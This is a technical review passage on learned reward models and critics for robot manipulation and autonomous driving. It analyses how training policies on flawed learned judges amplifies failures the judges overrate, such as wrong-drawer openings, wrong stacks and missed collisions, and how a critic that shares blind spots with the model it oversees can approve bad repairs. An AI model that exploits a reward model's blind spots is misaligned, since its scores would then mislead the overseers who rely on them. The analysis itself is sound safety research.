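A team that checked only Robometer's overall accuracy and the robot's success rate would have found nothing wrong. To explain why success and wrong-drawer failures rose together, *CriticHack* uses a standard formula for training that keeps a policy close to its old behaviour.

Let $p_i$ be the share of episodes that end in outcome $i$ before training, $q_i$ the share afterwards, and $r_i$ the outcome's score. Training then looks for the shares $q_i$ that maximise

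$$\sum_i q_i r_i-\beta\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

The first sum is the average score. The second measures how far the new behaviour has moved from the old, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. At the maximum, shifting a few episodes from one outcome to another can't improve the total. This requires $r_i-\beta\log(q_i/p_i)$ to be the same for every outcome, and solving for $q_i$ gives the tilt formula:

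$$q_i=\frac{p_i\,e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{r_j/\beta}}$$

An outcome's new share is proportional to its old share times $e^{r_i/\beta}$. In the drawer task, the starting policy's successes scored 0.64 on average, its wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and its other failures about 0.18. The calculation below uses $\beta=1$ and assumes that all episodes with the same outcome have the same score.

| Outcome | Share before | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Share × $e^{\text{score}}$ | Share after |
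|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 1.90 | 0.326 | 23.2% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 1.84 | 0.260 | 18.4% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.822 | 58.4% |
| Total | 100% | | | 1.408 | 100% |

An outcome becomes more common if its factor $e^{r_i/\beta}$ is greater than the average factor, here 1.408. When $\beta$ is large and training changes the policy only a little, this is nearly the same as scoring above the average, here 0.32. Wrong-drawer failures score slightly less than successes but still almost twice the average. Training therefore makes both successes and wrong-drawer failures more common, and low-scoring failures less common.

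The changes in individual episodes fit this explanation. After training from the warm start, 302 episodes that had failed in other ways became successes, and 189 such episodes became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 episodes changed from success to a wrong-drawer failure.

The researchers also applied the formula to the starting policy's individual episodes, choosing $\beta$ to match the increase in Robometer's score during training. It predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. The actual increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. Exact agreement is unlikely because the formula only accounts for changes in how often existing behaviours occur, while training can also produce new ones.

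### When success falls

Stronger training can have a different result if failures get the highest scores. In the warm-start policy's episodes, wrong-drawer failures scored 0.70 on average, successes 0.63 and other failures about 0.13. The shares below come from applying the same simplified calculation to these scores. A smaller $\beta$ lets training change the policy more.

| | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
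|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0% | 16.6% | 60.4% |
| $\beta=1$ | 29.7% | 23.0% | 47.3% |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 40.5% | 58.8% | 0.7% |
| $\beta=0.02$ | 4.0% | 96.0% | 0.0% |

At first, successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more common by replacing other failures. Once few other failures remain, wrong-drawer failures can become more common only by replacing successes. In real episodes, scores vary within each outcome, so the result of strong training depends on which outcome has the most episodes at the very top of the score range.

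*CriticHack* reports this decline in an experiment where the policy could choose only among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, each producing different movements. In two runs with one of the learning algorithms, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53 out of 64 episodes, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4. Anyone monitoring the success rate would notice a fall like this, but in the main experiment the success rate did not reveal the problem.

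### Predicting the effect on a stacking task

The researchers tested the formula's predictions on a task in which a robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A second cube of a slightly different red stood nearby as a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so swapping the two cubes largely swapped which one it stacked.

In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure could replace any other episode. Here, an agent that favours one position uses the other less, so a wrong stack mostly replaces a correct one. Wrong stacks should therefore become more common only if they score higher than correct stacks.

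Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from one particular position, regardless of which cube was there. When the decoy was in that position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55. The researchers predicted that training would increase wrong stacks, and they rose from 20% to 69% of episodes. With the two cubes swapped, the researchers predicted no increase. Wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero, and successes rose to 88%.

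In a third arrangement, the decoy was back in the favoured position but blue in half the episodes. Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue cube, so across both colours the other position scored higher. Wrong stacks disappeared again, as predicted.

The researchers fixed all three predictions before training. The results are strong evidence for the formula because the same reward model and starting policy produced opposite outcomes in different arrangements.

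### A check before training

The formula uses only the starting policy's episodes, so a team can apply it before training. The check in *CriticHack* has four steps:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test episodes.
2. Label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every episode with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the episodes they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

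The comparison is with all episodes in the drawer task and with correct stacks in the stacking task. The check needs 120 to 512 labelled episodes, while a single training run has 5,040. A simulator can supply the labels, or a person can label the episodes by watching the recordings.

Its prediction was right in all nine main experiments, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. It would also have worked on the real robot's recordings, where Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures an average of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all episodes.

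Accuracy on the difficult failures alone is less informative. In the experiments with 24 noise patterns, the AUROC for successes against wrong-drawer failures barely correlated (0.10) with the change in those failures. The difference between the wrong-drawer failures' score and the average correlated with that change at 0.80.

The check works only if someone already knows which kind of failure to look for and the starting policy produces it. It would therefore miss an exploit that appears late in training, like the one in Road Runner. The nine experiments also cover only two tasks, both with the same kind of blind spot.

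If the check predicts a problem, the reward has to change, because training more gently only delays the increase in wrong-drawer failures. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" made the ranking worse, because Robometer gives high scores to opening the middle drawer under both instructions.

A small success classifier trained on 384 episodes labelled by the simulator raised success by 15.8 points from the warm start, without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Multiplying its score by Robometer's gave almost the same result, so Robometer added nothing measurable once the task had its own classifier. But this approach needs labels for every task, which a general-purpose model is supposed to make unnecessary.

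### Putting the other objects back

*CriticHack* also proposes a fix that needs no labels of success or failure. After each simulated episode, a program moves every object not named in the instruction back to its original position, renders the eight camera images again, and gives them to Robometer. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer as it was at the start, so the robot seems to have achieved nothing.

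With these images, the average score fell from 0.61 to 0.19 for wrong-drawer failures, but only from 0.64 to 0.61 for successes. The check therefore predicted no increase in wrong-drawer failures. The table shows the results of training on the new scores.

| Task | Success before | Success after | Wrong-object failures before | Wrong-object failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, simulated | 17% | 31% | 14% | 16% |
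| Drawer, real robot | 11% | 18% | 8% | 11% |
| Stacking, decoy in the favoured position | 19% | 82% | 20% | 0% |

Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from restoring the objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved more than a millimetre, made the robot worse. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had also moved another drawer slightly, so the rule withheld the reward from nearly all of them. After training with this rule, the robot succeeded in only 25 of 512 episodes.

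The repair needs a simulator that can reset individual objects, and someone has to specify which objects each instruction refers to. In the drawer task, it worked no better than rewarding the robot with the simulator's own measurement. It would help most when a simulator contains many tasks and nobody has written a success test for each.

It also hides side effects. If a robot knocked over a glass while opening the right drawer, the new images would show the glass standing. Robometer could not lower the score for the accident, so a separate violation detector would have to penalise it.

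### What current models notice and overlook

Wrong objects are only one source of error. In November 2026, Liang and colleagues tested 27 reward models and general-purpose models on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. The failures in the videos occurred naturally while learned policies controlled the robots. Annotators marked when each task requirement was met and when it stopped being met.

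The best models were useful for choosing between whole recordings. Given several attempts at the same task, three of them picked the most complete attempt at least three quarters of the time, while a random choice would be right less than half the time. Robometer and RoboReward each gave their highest scores to a tenth of recordings that contained about twice the usual share of completed tasks.

Robometer also did well on failures in which the robot made the right motion without the intended effect or broke one of the task's requirements, rarely scoring them as high as a typical success. This is consistent with the drawer results, because in that task a failure only had to score above the average to become more common. So a model can be accurate enough to filter existing recordings and still be risky to use as a reward for training.

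The models were much worse at detecting lost progress during an attempt. The table shows the recall and precision of three models in judging whether progress had fallen from one second to the next. GPT-6.1 Sol is a general-purpose OpenAI model.

| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, smaller version | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer | 26% | 18% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown two images at a time | 36% | 33% |
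| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole sequence | 24% | 74% |

RoboReward has only five possible scores, too few to register most changes. Robometer missed most real losses and reported many that had not happened.

Detection also depended on the type of failure. General-purpose models detected dropped objects fairly often, but when a robot put an object in the wrong place, they reported a loss of progress hardly more often than usual. Specialised reward models did better on wrong placements, although none detected more than half of them. Liang and colleagues suggest that a drop looks like a setback, whereas a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction.

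Robometer was better at detecting when a robot undid something it had already achieved, such as knocking over a shelf after putting the books back. It detected more than half of these cases. VLAC-Cut detected few of them, although it had the best overall balance of recall and precision for lost progress among the specialised single-camera models.

Some errors came from the camera's position. Over a third of the single-camera views did not fully show whether the task was complete, and nearly every model was less accurate on them. None of the models, as tested, could answer that there was too little evidence. When the camera showed nothing relevant, most models that compared two images still reported progress. More cameras helped the five models that accept each view as a separate input. They did better with a poor view plus two others than with a good view alone.

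## Driving policies trained on learned judgements of collisions and violations

Visual reward models are also used for self-driving cars, where the events that matter most are collisions, departures from the road and broken traffic rules. Recordings of human drivers contain few of these events, and researchers cannot stage them in traffic. Since 2025, several teams have trained models to judge these events and used the judgements to train driving policies or to choose between policies. Combined driving scores usually rose, but collisions fell less consistently, and in some tests they did not fall at all.

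### Exact checks and learned judges

A simulator stores the position, size and heading of every object, so software can detect a collision by testing whether two objects' outlines overlap. This is true of CARLA, the simulator where Kahn and colleagues trained their car on a segmentation network's lane labels.

A similar calculation works on recordings of real traffic if someone has marked every vehicle and mapped the road. NAVSIM, a benchmark built from such recordings, simulates the car following a planned path for four seconds while the other road users move as they originally did. The replayed drivers can't react, so NAVSIM may count a crash that a real driver would have avoided by braking.

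Most driving video is not annotated with object positions. OpenDV, the largest public collection, contains 1,700 hours of footage without them. Video from a generative model also lacks them, because the model produces only pixels. In both cases, a learned judge has to estimate from the images whether a collision occurred. Companies with commercial fleets face the same problem, and Waymo uses a learned judge called the Critic.

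### What the driving scores measure

NAVSIM gives each planned path several scores between 0 and 1. The last two rows of the table are additions from DriveReward, the first learned judge described below.

| Score | What lowers it |
|---|---|
| No collision (NC) | The car causes a collision |
| Drivable-area compliance (DAC) | The car leaves the road surface |
| Time to collision (TTC) | The car would soon hit something if everyone kept their speed and direction |
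| Progress (EP) | The car advances too little along its route |
| Comfort (C) | The car brakes, accelerates or turns too sharply |
| Command following (CF) | The car ends up far to one side of where the human driver went |
| Legality (LG) | The car crosses a solid line (0.5) or runs a red light (0) |

The combined driving score, known as PDMS, is

$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

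Benchmarks report averages multiplied by 100, so a no-collision score of 97.5 means that the car caused a collision in roughly 2.5% of scenes.

Because the first two scores multiply the rest, a collision reduces the whole score to zero. For example, a path that has a progress score of 0.8 and is perfect except for ending in a collision has a true score of 0. If a learned judge misses both the collision and the short time to collision before it, the path scores $(4+5+2)/12=0.92$. If the judge misses the collision but detects the short time to collision, the path still scores 0.5.

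### Collisions that never happened

In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model to predict all seven scores. Its inputs are an image from the front camera, the car's speed and acceleration, a navigation command such as "turn left", and the planned path. It writes an explanation and then the scores. The model is an event predictor, since any collision would happen up to four seconds in the future. Its collision labels came from NAVSIM's rules.

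To get examples of failures, Chen and colleagues combined each recorded scene with paths that the car had not taken. Some paths came from a bank of other drives that matched the car's current motion, and others came from planning programs, which make different mistakes from people. A path that runs into a parked van becomes an example of a collision, even though nobody hit the van. The image needs no editing because it shows the moment before this path separates from the one the car took.

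Such failures can be very close to good driving. In *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, which uses a different training method, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched a library of 16,000 paths for ones that stayed within a metre of the human driver's path on average but scored zero in NAVSIM. They found at least one for 86% of their training samples, at a median distance of 80 centimetres. A judge has to distinguish such paths from good ones using one camera image.

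Fixed rules produced six of DriveReward's seven labels. For the seventh, legality, Chen and colleagues used Qwen3.5, a much larger general-purpose model. They drew the car's path on the image, marked any collision or departure from the road, and asked Qwen3.5 whether the car ran a red light or crossed a solid line. Qwen3.5 also wrote the explanations that DriveReward learned to imitate. Training without those explanations lowered DriveReward's accuracy on collisions from 80.6% to 71.3%.

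### How accurate the judge is

The test used 5,000 samples from scenes outside the training set. The middle column gives the best result on each score among six general-purpose models that did not receive DriveReward's training.

| Score | Best general-purpose model | DriveReward |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 64.2% | 80.6% |
| Drivable area | 63.9% | 81.2% |
| Command following | 80.1% | 99.9% |
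| Legality | 80.6% | 97.6% |

DriveReward was wrong about collisions in almost one case in five, and this figure doesn't separate misses from false alarms. Its accuracy is also closer to a trivial baseline than it looks. Two of the general-purpose models scored only about 30% on collisions, but if each case is a yes-or-no question, reversing their answers would have scored about 70%.

The result for command following is surprisingly high, given that the label depends on where the human driver ended up and DriveReward doesn't receive that information. Perhaps the wrong paths in the dataset were so far off that DriveReward could identify them from the command alone.

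The 97.6% for legality needs the most caution. Qwen3.5 is the only source of legality labels that Chen and colleagues describe, for both training and testing, and they mention no human check. The figure therefore measures how often DriveReward agrees with Qwen3.5. If Qwen3.5 regularly missed red lights against a low sun, DriveReward would learn to miss them too, and the test would count its answers as correct. Only labels from another source, such as people or traffic-light records, could reveal errors that both models make.

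Of the six general-purpose models, two smaller versions of Qwen3.5 scored 79% and 81% on legality, while the other four scored between 59% and 74%. The Qwen models may be better at reading traffic scenes, but they are also likely to share some of the labeller's mistakes because they come from the same model family. Violations were rare in the training data, and if they were equally rare in the test, a judge that called every path legal would also have scored well.

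### What happened to collisions

Chen and colleagues used DriveReward's predicted PDMS as the reward for three driving policies that had already learned to imitate human drivers. They also trained two of the policies on the exact score from NAVSIM's rules. They measured all the results with NAVSIM's rules, so DriveReward's errors could not inflate them.

| Policy and reward | No collision | Drivable area | Progress | Combined |
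|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B, before | 97.5 | 89.7 | 74.9 | 80.8 |
| trained on DriveReward | 97.5 | 91.2 | 76.6 | 82.2 |
| trained on exact rules | 96.9 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 83.3 |
| InternVL3-8B, before | 98.3 | 93.7 | 79.4 | 85.6 |
| trained on DriveReward | 98.4 | 94.8 | 80.9 | 86.8 |
| trained on exact rules | 97.9 | 94.8 | 84.7 | 87.9 |
| DiffusionDriveV2, before | 97.2 | 97.0 | 86.8 | 89.1 |
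| trained on DriveReward | 98.2 | 97.6 | 87.2 | 90.7 |

For the two InternVL3 policies, the combined score rose because the cars stayed on the road more often and made more progress. Their collisions hardly changed. Collisions clearly fell only for DiffusionDriveV2, from roughly 2.8% of scenes to 1.8%.

The judge's errors can't be the whole reason, because the policies trained on the exact rules collided slightly more often than before training. A policy can raise its PDMS by driving faster even if it crashes slightly more. For InternVL3-2B, the extra 5.4 points of progress added about 2 points to PDMS, while the additional collisions subtracted about half a point.

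DriveReward did less well in a second experiment. A policy called AdaThinkDrive proposed four paths for each scene, and DriveReward picked the one with the highest predicted score. The combined score rose from 90.3 to 90.5, while a perfect choice would have reached 93.0. Progress rose from 84.4 to 87.1, but the no-collision score fell from 98.4 to 98.0 and the time-to-collision score from 95.2 to 94.1. This could have happened because picking the highest predicted score favours paths whose dangers DriveReward has missed, or because DriveReward overrates fast paths.

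Chen and colleagues also tried adding DriveReward's command and legality scores to the exact rules:

$$\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+2\,\text{CF}+2\,\text{LG}}{16}$$

For all three policies tested this way, the no-collision score was 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than with the rules alone. Neither added score measures collisions, but adding them cuts the weight of progress from 5/12 to 5/16, so a policy gains less by risking a crash for speed. Chen and colleagues don't report a run with both added scores fixed at 1, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from this change in weights.

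Under the same formula, running a red light lowers the reward by at most 2/16, or 0.125. If doing so raised the progress score by more than 0.4, the total reward would be higher even with a perfect judge.

Bench2Drive, a benchmark in CARLA, tests policies on longer drives, where early mistakes affect what a policy meets later. Training on DriveReward raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's driving score from 40.2 to 51.4, and training on the exact rules raised it to 55.0. DriveReward thus produced about three quarters of the improvement that the exact rules did, although its driving data came from real roads and it had never been adapted to CARLA's images. This is good evidence that a learned judge can teach useful driving. It is weak evidence about collisions, because the driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for every kind of infraction, and Chen and colleagues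 give no separate collision figure. Comfort fell sharply, from 42.9 to 19.2 with DriveReward and to 14.8 with the exact rules.

### Judging a predicted video

DriveReward has to infer the future from the present. Another approach is to generate a video of what would happen and look for a collision in it. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) built a world model, a model that predicts what will follow from an action. It takes just under a second of front-camera video and a planned path, and generates the next four seconds of video. A separate model, Video2Reward, then scores the generated video.

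World models trained only on human driving tend to generate a safe outcome even for a dangerous path, because their training data contains few accidents. The judge would then miss the collision because the video doesn't show it. To counter this, the team added 88,000 clips from CARLA to the real footage, about half of them hazardous. In these clips, a competent program drove for one second, then another took over for four seconds and made the car swerve, force its way into another lane, or accelerate into the vehicle ahead with its brakes disabled.

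Video2Reward learned from 35,000 of the CARLA clips, labelled with the simulator's infraction scores, which penalise collisions, red-light violations, leaving the road and driving unreasonably slowly. The team then applied the model to generated videos of real streets. The model had no real accidents to learn from, so it relies on simulated crashes looking enough like real ones.

The main test used 300 difficult NAVSIM scenes in which one of two planning programs failed and the other succeeded. The system generated a video for each program's path and chose the path with the higher reward.

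| Method of choosing | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Always the first program | 47.7 |
| Always the second program | 47.2 |
| Average of the two paths | 66.8 |
| ReSim without simulated clips | 69.7 |
| ReSim | 74.1 |
| Perfect choice | 94.2 |

The two programs' averages add up to 94.9, and the better path in each scene averages 94.2, so the worse path must average about 0.7. With a score of 74.1, ReSim must have chosen the better path in nearly four scenes out of five. That is far better than chance, but each scene had one clear failure and one clear success. Yang, Chitta and colleagues report only the combined score, so it's unknown how many of ReSim's errors were missed collisions.

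The front camera can't show a car approaching from behind or alongside. The generated video can also be wrong. In the team's examples of failure, the car passes through a parapet, and objects change after being hidden from view. A judge could interpret the images in the parapet video correctly and still miss the collision.

Nobody has yet trained a policy on these rewards, so there are no collision results for such a policy. The main obstacle is slow video generation. A four-second video takes two minutes on one high-end graphics processor, so scoring 100,000 paths would take about 139 days.

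### A faster world model

*DreamerAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) made such training practical with a world model that predicts a compressed description of the next camera image instead of generating video. The judge evaluates that description directly. *DreamerAD* also cut the computing steps per image from 100 to one, and a prediction now takes 0.03 seconds.

NAVSIM's rules labelled 256 possible paths per scene. For each path, the judge learned to predict eight scores at half-second intervals, which show whether and when the path becomes dangerous. The scores include ones for collisions, traffic lights and driving in the right direction. The safety scores enter the reward as logarithms, like the success probabilities in robot manipulation, so a near-certain collision outweighs any gain in progress.

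Yang, Zheng and colleagues limited the paths to those ending within 10 metres ahead of or behind the human driver's position, 5 metres to either side and 20 degrees of heading, because their world model had learned from near-expert driving and was unreliable on paths that were very different. The policy also explored only paths from this set during training. With two other exploration methods, which produced jagged paths, its combined score on NAVSIM's second version was 86.6 and 87.0, compared with 87.7 when it explored only the limited set. The team attributes the lower scores to worse predictions and biased rewards on the jagged paths. Restricting the paths avoids the cases where the judge is least reliable, but it also means the policy is never trained to recover from a large mistake.

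Collisions fell more on the second version of the benchmark than on the first. On the second, the no-collision score rose from 97.1 to 98.0, so roughly a third of the collisions disappeared. On the first, it rose only from 97.9 to 98.0. The combined score rose by about 2.5 points on both. The team doesn't report the judge's accuracy, so readers can't tell which collisions it missed. The judge's input also lacks anything missing from the world model's prediction, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a van.

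### Driving without a collision penalty

*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested in CARLA whether a policy could learn to avoid collisions from a learned judge that recognises danger, without ever receiving a penalty for a collision.

The reward has two learned parts. In the first, the image-and-text model CLIP compares an overhead picture of the scene with two sentences, one about a clear road and the other about two cars that have collided. In the second, an object detector looks for people, bicycles, motorcycles and animals in the front-camera image. If it finds any, a larger model describes the risk from several recent frames, for example that a pedestrian is crossing ahead, and CLIP compares the image with that description. The combined result sets the speed at which the car earns the most reward, so the car earns more by slowing down when a scene looks dangerous. The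 reward normally also includes a large penalty for collisions.

The first part, the sentence about two cars, doesn't describe hitting a cyclist. The second part covers cyclists, but only if the detector finds them, and its list omits other hazards such as fallen trees. The overhead picture uses the simulator's exact data about the scene. A real car would have to build that picture from its own sensors, which would introduce further errors.

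With the penalty in place, the finished policy reached its destination on 57% of test drives and collided on about 20%. Huang and colleagues' previous system, VLM-RL, which has only the first part, reached its destination on 40% and collided on about 10%. The new policy collided more often, but at an average speed of 1.8 km/h, compared with 10.1 km/h for VLM-RL.

Huang and colleagues then removed the penalty and trained three systems again. The third, ChatScene, uses a hand-written reward for smooth driving and has no learned judge. Hitting another vehicle still ended the episode, so the car lost all the reward it could have earned afterwards. Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist had no consequence. Those collisions are therefore the better test of whether training with the judge makes a car avoid people.

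| Reward | Episodes with a vehicle collision | Episodes in which the car hit a person | Total collisions with people | Distance per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene | 81% | 33% | 556 | 1,390 m |
| VLM-RL | 17% | 34% | 608 | 1,024 m |
| DriveVLM-RL | 23% | 27% | 476 | 865 m |

Huang and colleagues conclude that their system, DriveVLM-RL, gives vulnerable road users the strongest protection, but the evidence for this is weak. The total of 476 is an average over three training runs, and the standard deviation of 176 is larger than the gap to either of the other systems. DriveVLM-RL also drove the shortest distance. Dividing the share of episodes that had a collision with a vulnerable road user by the distance driven gives about 0.32 such episodes per kilometre for DriveVLM-RL, 0.33 for VLM-RL and 0.24 for ChatScene. This calculation is rough, because an episode counts once however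 many people the car hits, but it removes the apparent advantage over a reward that ignores people.

In the test drives, the policies trained with and without the penalty both collided about 20% of the time. With ten routes and three training runs, that is only about six collisions for each policy, too few to show that the penalty makes no difference.

### Exploiting a driving score

The simplest way to exploit a safety score is to stay still. Prescott and Mayhew prevented this by also rewarding speed, and PDMS discourages it with a progress term. Huang and colleagues retrained older systems for comparison, including VLM-RM, which rewards a car according to how closely CLIP matches the scene to a description of the goal. Its policy had no collisions in testing but covered an average of only 3.6 metres per drive. LORD, which only penalises resemblance to a dangerous scene, produced a policy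 that covered 4.1 metres.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026, *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*) found two weaknesses in a score from Waymo, the self-driving company. People rate up to three possible paths for each scene, and a fixed formula scores a new path by how close it comes to them. The formula checks the car's position only at three and five seconds, so the car could stray between those times without affecting the score. It also counts only the best match, so a policy can aim for whichever highly rated path is easiest to copy.

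For training, Lu and colleagues changed the formula to check the position every second and to give weight to all the rated paths. With both changes, the best score on scenes kept out of training rose from 7.99 to 8.21. The extra position checks alone lowered it slightly, to 7.97. But these results use the official score, which checks the position at only two moments, so it could not measure any improvement between them.

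In one of Lu and colleagues' comparison runs, the score on the training scenes kept rising, to 8.16, while the score on the other scenes fell. They describe this as a sign of reward hacking. It could also be ordinary overfitting to the 338 training sequences, because exploiting a loophole in the formula would raise the score on new scenes too.

Waymo's formula is fixed and its ratings come from people, so the question remains open for learned judges. None of the experiments above on DriveReward, ReSim, DreamerAD and DriveVLM-RL included a search for high-scoring driving that ends in a collision, or a check on whether such driving became more common during training. The closest evidence of a problem is the lower no-collision score when DriveReward picked the paths. By the tilt formula from the drawer experiments, training makes a missed collision more common if its score is above the average.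 In the example at the start, the missed collision scored 0.92, above InternVL3-2B's average of 0.81 before training.

NAVSIM's rules identify every simulated collision, so a team could do the missing audit with little work by counting the collisions that the judge misses before and after training.

Zhang and colleagues don't use a learned reward. They run NAVSIM's rules once, before training, to find the failing paths close to each human path, then train the policy to imitate the human path and keep away from the failing ones. A failure that the rules miss is not among the paths to avoid, but the policy earns no reward for moving towards it. On NAVSIM's set of difficult scenes, their policy's combined score was 4.1% higher than that of the best comparable system.

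## Event detection in commercial self-driving fleets

NAVSIM's rules identify every collision in its simulations, but nobody has a complete record of what a commercial fleet does on real roads. A fleet also drives too much for people to watch it all. In October 2025, Waymo's driverless cars were covering about two million miles a week, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a document from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is 100,000 hours of driving a week, which would take 2,500 people working full-time to watch at normal speed.

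Driverless cars also lack takeovers, which provided LaND's labels, because no one is on board to take over. Programs therefore have to choose which moments engineers examine and which ones the cars learn from. An event that no program selects and no outsider reports is unlikely to change how the cars drive.

### Waymo's Critic and its two learning loops

Waymo's December 2025 post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three systems. The Driver controls the car, the Simulator generates traffic for the Driver to practise in, and the Critic evaluates the driving. Waymo builds all three from one large model, which combines camera, lidar and radar data.

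Each system starts as a set of large "teacher" models. These are too big to run in a car or to evaluate hundreds of millions of miles in a data centre, so Waymo uses them to train smaller "student" models. The Critic's students search driving logs for problems and rate the driving. They are trained on signals that the Critic's teachers produce by analysing driving, so they may copy their teachers' mistakes, as DriveReward may have copied Qwen3.5's.

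According to a later Waymo post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, the Critic looks for rough turns and uncomfortable braking as well as unsafe driving and traffic violations. It examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of miles in simulation. One person watching nonstop would need about 57,000 years to review ten billion miles driven at 20 miles an hour.

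What Waymo calls its outer learning loop starts on real roads:

1. The Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's logs.
2. Waymo generates better behaviour for the same situations and trains the Driver on it.
3. The Simulator tests the changes, and the Critic verifies that they fixed the problem.
4. Waymo releases the new software once its safety process has found no unreasonable risk.

The post doesn't explain how Waymo generates the better behaviour. It says the company used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers and now has far more driverless than human mileage. The Critic's selections therefore matter more than they would have when human drivers supplied most of the examples.

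The Simulator and the Critic run the inner loop entirely in simulation. The Driver practises by reinforcement learning, receiving rewards or penalties for its actions. In this loop the Critic detects violations, and when it misses one, the Driver gets undeserved credit.

### One detector for the problem and the repair

The Critic appears in both loops, so a single blind spot could affect training in three places. For example, it might fail to detect when a car passes too close to a cyclist at night.

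| Stage | The Critic's task | Effect of the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Searching road logs | Flag poor driving | Waymo generates no better example |
| Training in simulation | Help to reward or penalise the Driver | Passing too close costs nothing, and may save time |
| Testing a repair | Verify the fix | A repair that doesn't work passes the test |

The third effect matters even if someone else finds the problem. If a cyclist complained and engineers wrote a fix, the fix would pass the Critic whether or not the cars now kept their distance from cyclists.

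Random misses are much less serious in a large fleet, because the same behaviour recurs. Imagine two detectors that each catch half of all close passes. The first misses passes at random, while the second catches every pass by day and none at night. If the fleet makes ten close passes at night, the chance that the first detector misses all ten is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%, while the second will miss all ten. More driving would make the first detector's errors matter even less, but it would not reveal that the second misses passes at night.

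The shared foundation is another possible weakness. If an error in the underlying model hid a cyclist from both the Driver and the Critic, the car would pass too close and the Critic would not flag it. Waymo says that without a strong Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". The Critic can be a larger model than the Driver, and it can also use the part of the log that shows what happened next. Whether these advantages are enough depends on how often the two make the same mistakes, and neither post gives that figure.

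### Checks outside the Critic

Waymo describes several other safeguards, including a separate program in the car that checks every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any that fail. It does the same job as the Blocker in the Atari games, so it could prevent a violation that the Critic had never penalised. But it may not be fully independent, because the shared foundation model also produces signals for validating the car's path, according to the December post.

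Riders and local residents can report bad driving too. Their reports don't depend on any of Waymo's models, although riders can't report what an empty car does. People also take part in release decisions through a Safety Framework Steering Committee and a Safety Board (Waymo, 2025). Waymo says these decisions draw on several evaluation methods and expert judgement, but it doesn't say how much of the evidence comes from the Critic. If the Critic misses bad driving, a committee could still see a good test result.

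Waymo's two posts don't give the Critic's recall, precision or false-alarm rate for any type of event. They also don't report how often students disagree with their teachers, what share of known problems the Critic found first, or how often a repair it had approved later failed on the road. DriveReward, a much smaller research project, does report its accuracy on collisions.

The false-alarm rate matters because the fleet drives so many miles. At its 2025 mileage, one false alarm per 1,000 miles would produce 2,000 false reports a week. Engineers couldn't study them all, and the outer loop might try to correct driving that had nothing wrong with it.

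It is also hard for outsiders to judge how realistic Waymo's simulator is. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) says that Waabi, a competitor, reports a score of 99.7% for its simulator on its own measure of realism. Waymo cites internal benchmarks but gives no comparable score. If simulated traffic behaves differently from real traffic, the Critic could judge a test correctly and still approve a repair that fails on the road.

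There is good evidence that the whole system avoids serious crashes. Waymo reports that, over more than 100 million miles, its cars had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. But serious crashes are hard to overlook even without a Critic, while an illegal manoeuvre that harms no one may leave no record unless a detector or a witness notices it.

### Cruise's collision detector

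Some detectors in a car control its immediate actions and play no part in training. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The Cruise car braked hard but still hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), as IoT World Today's *Cruise Recalls, Updates Its Self-Driving Cars After Accident* reports.

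Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) traces the second movement to the software that detects collisions and chooses a response. The car either pulls over or stays where it is, depending on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The software detected this collision but misclassified it as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed still. An evaluation that counted only misses and false alarms would have scored this as a correct detection, because a collision had happened.

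This mistake caused a serious injury when it happened once at run time, but if a reward model made it once in millions of miles, it would hardly affect training, because one wrong label has little influence among so many.

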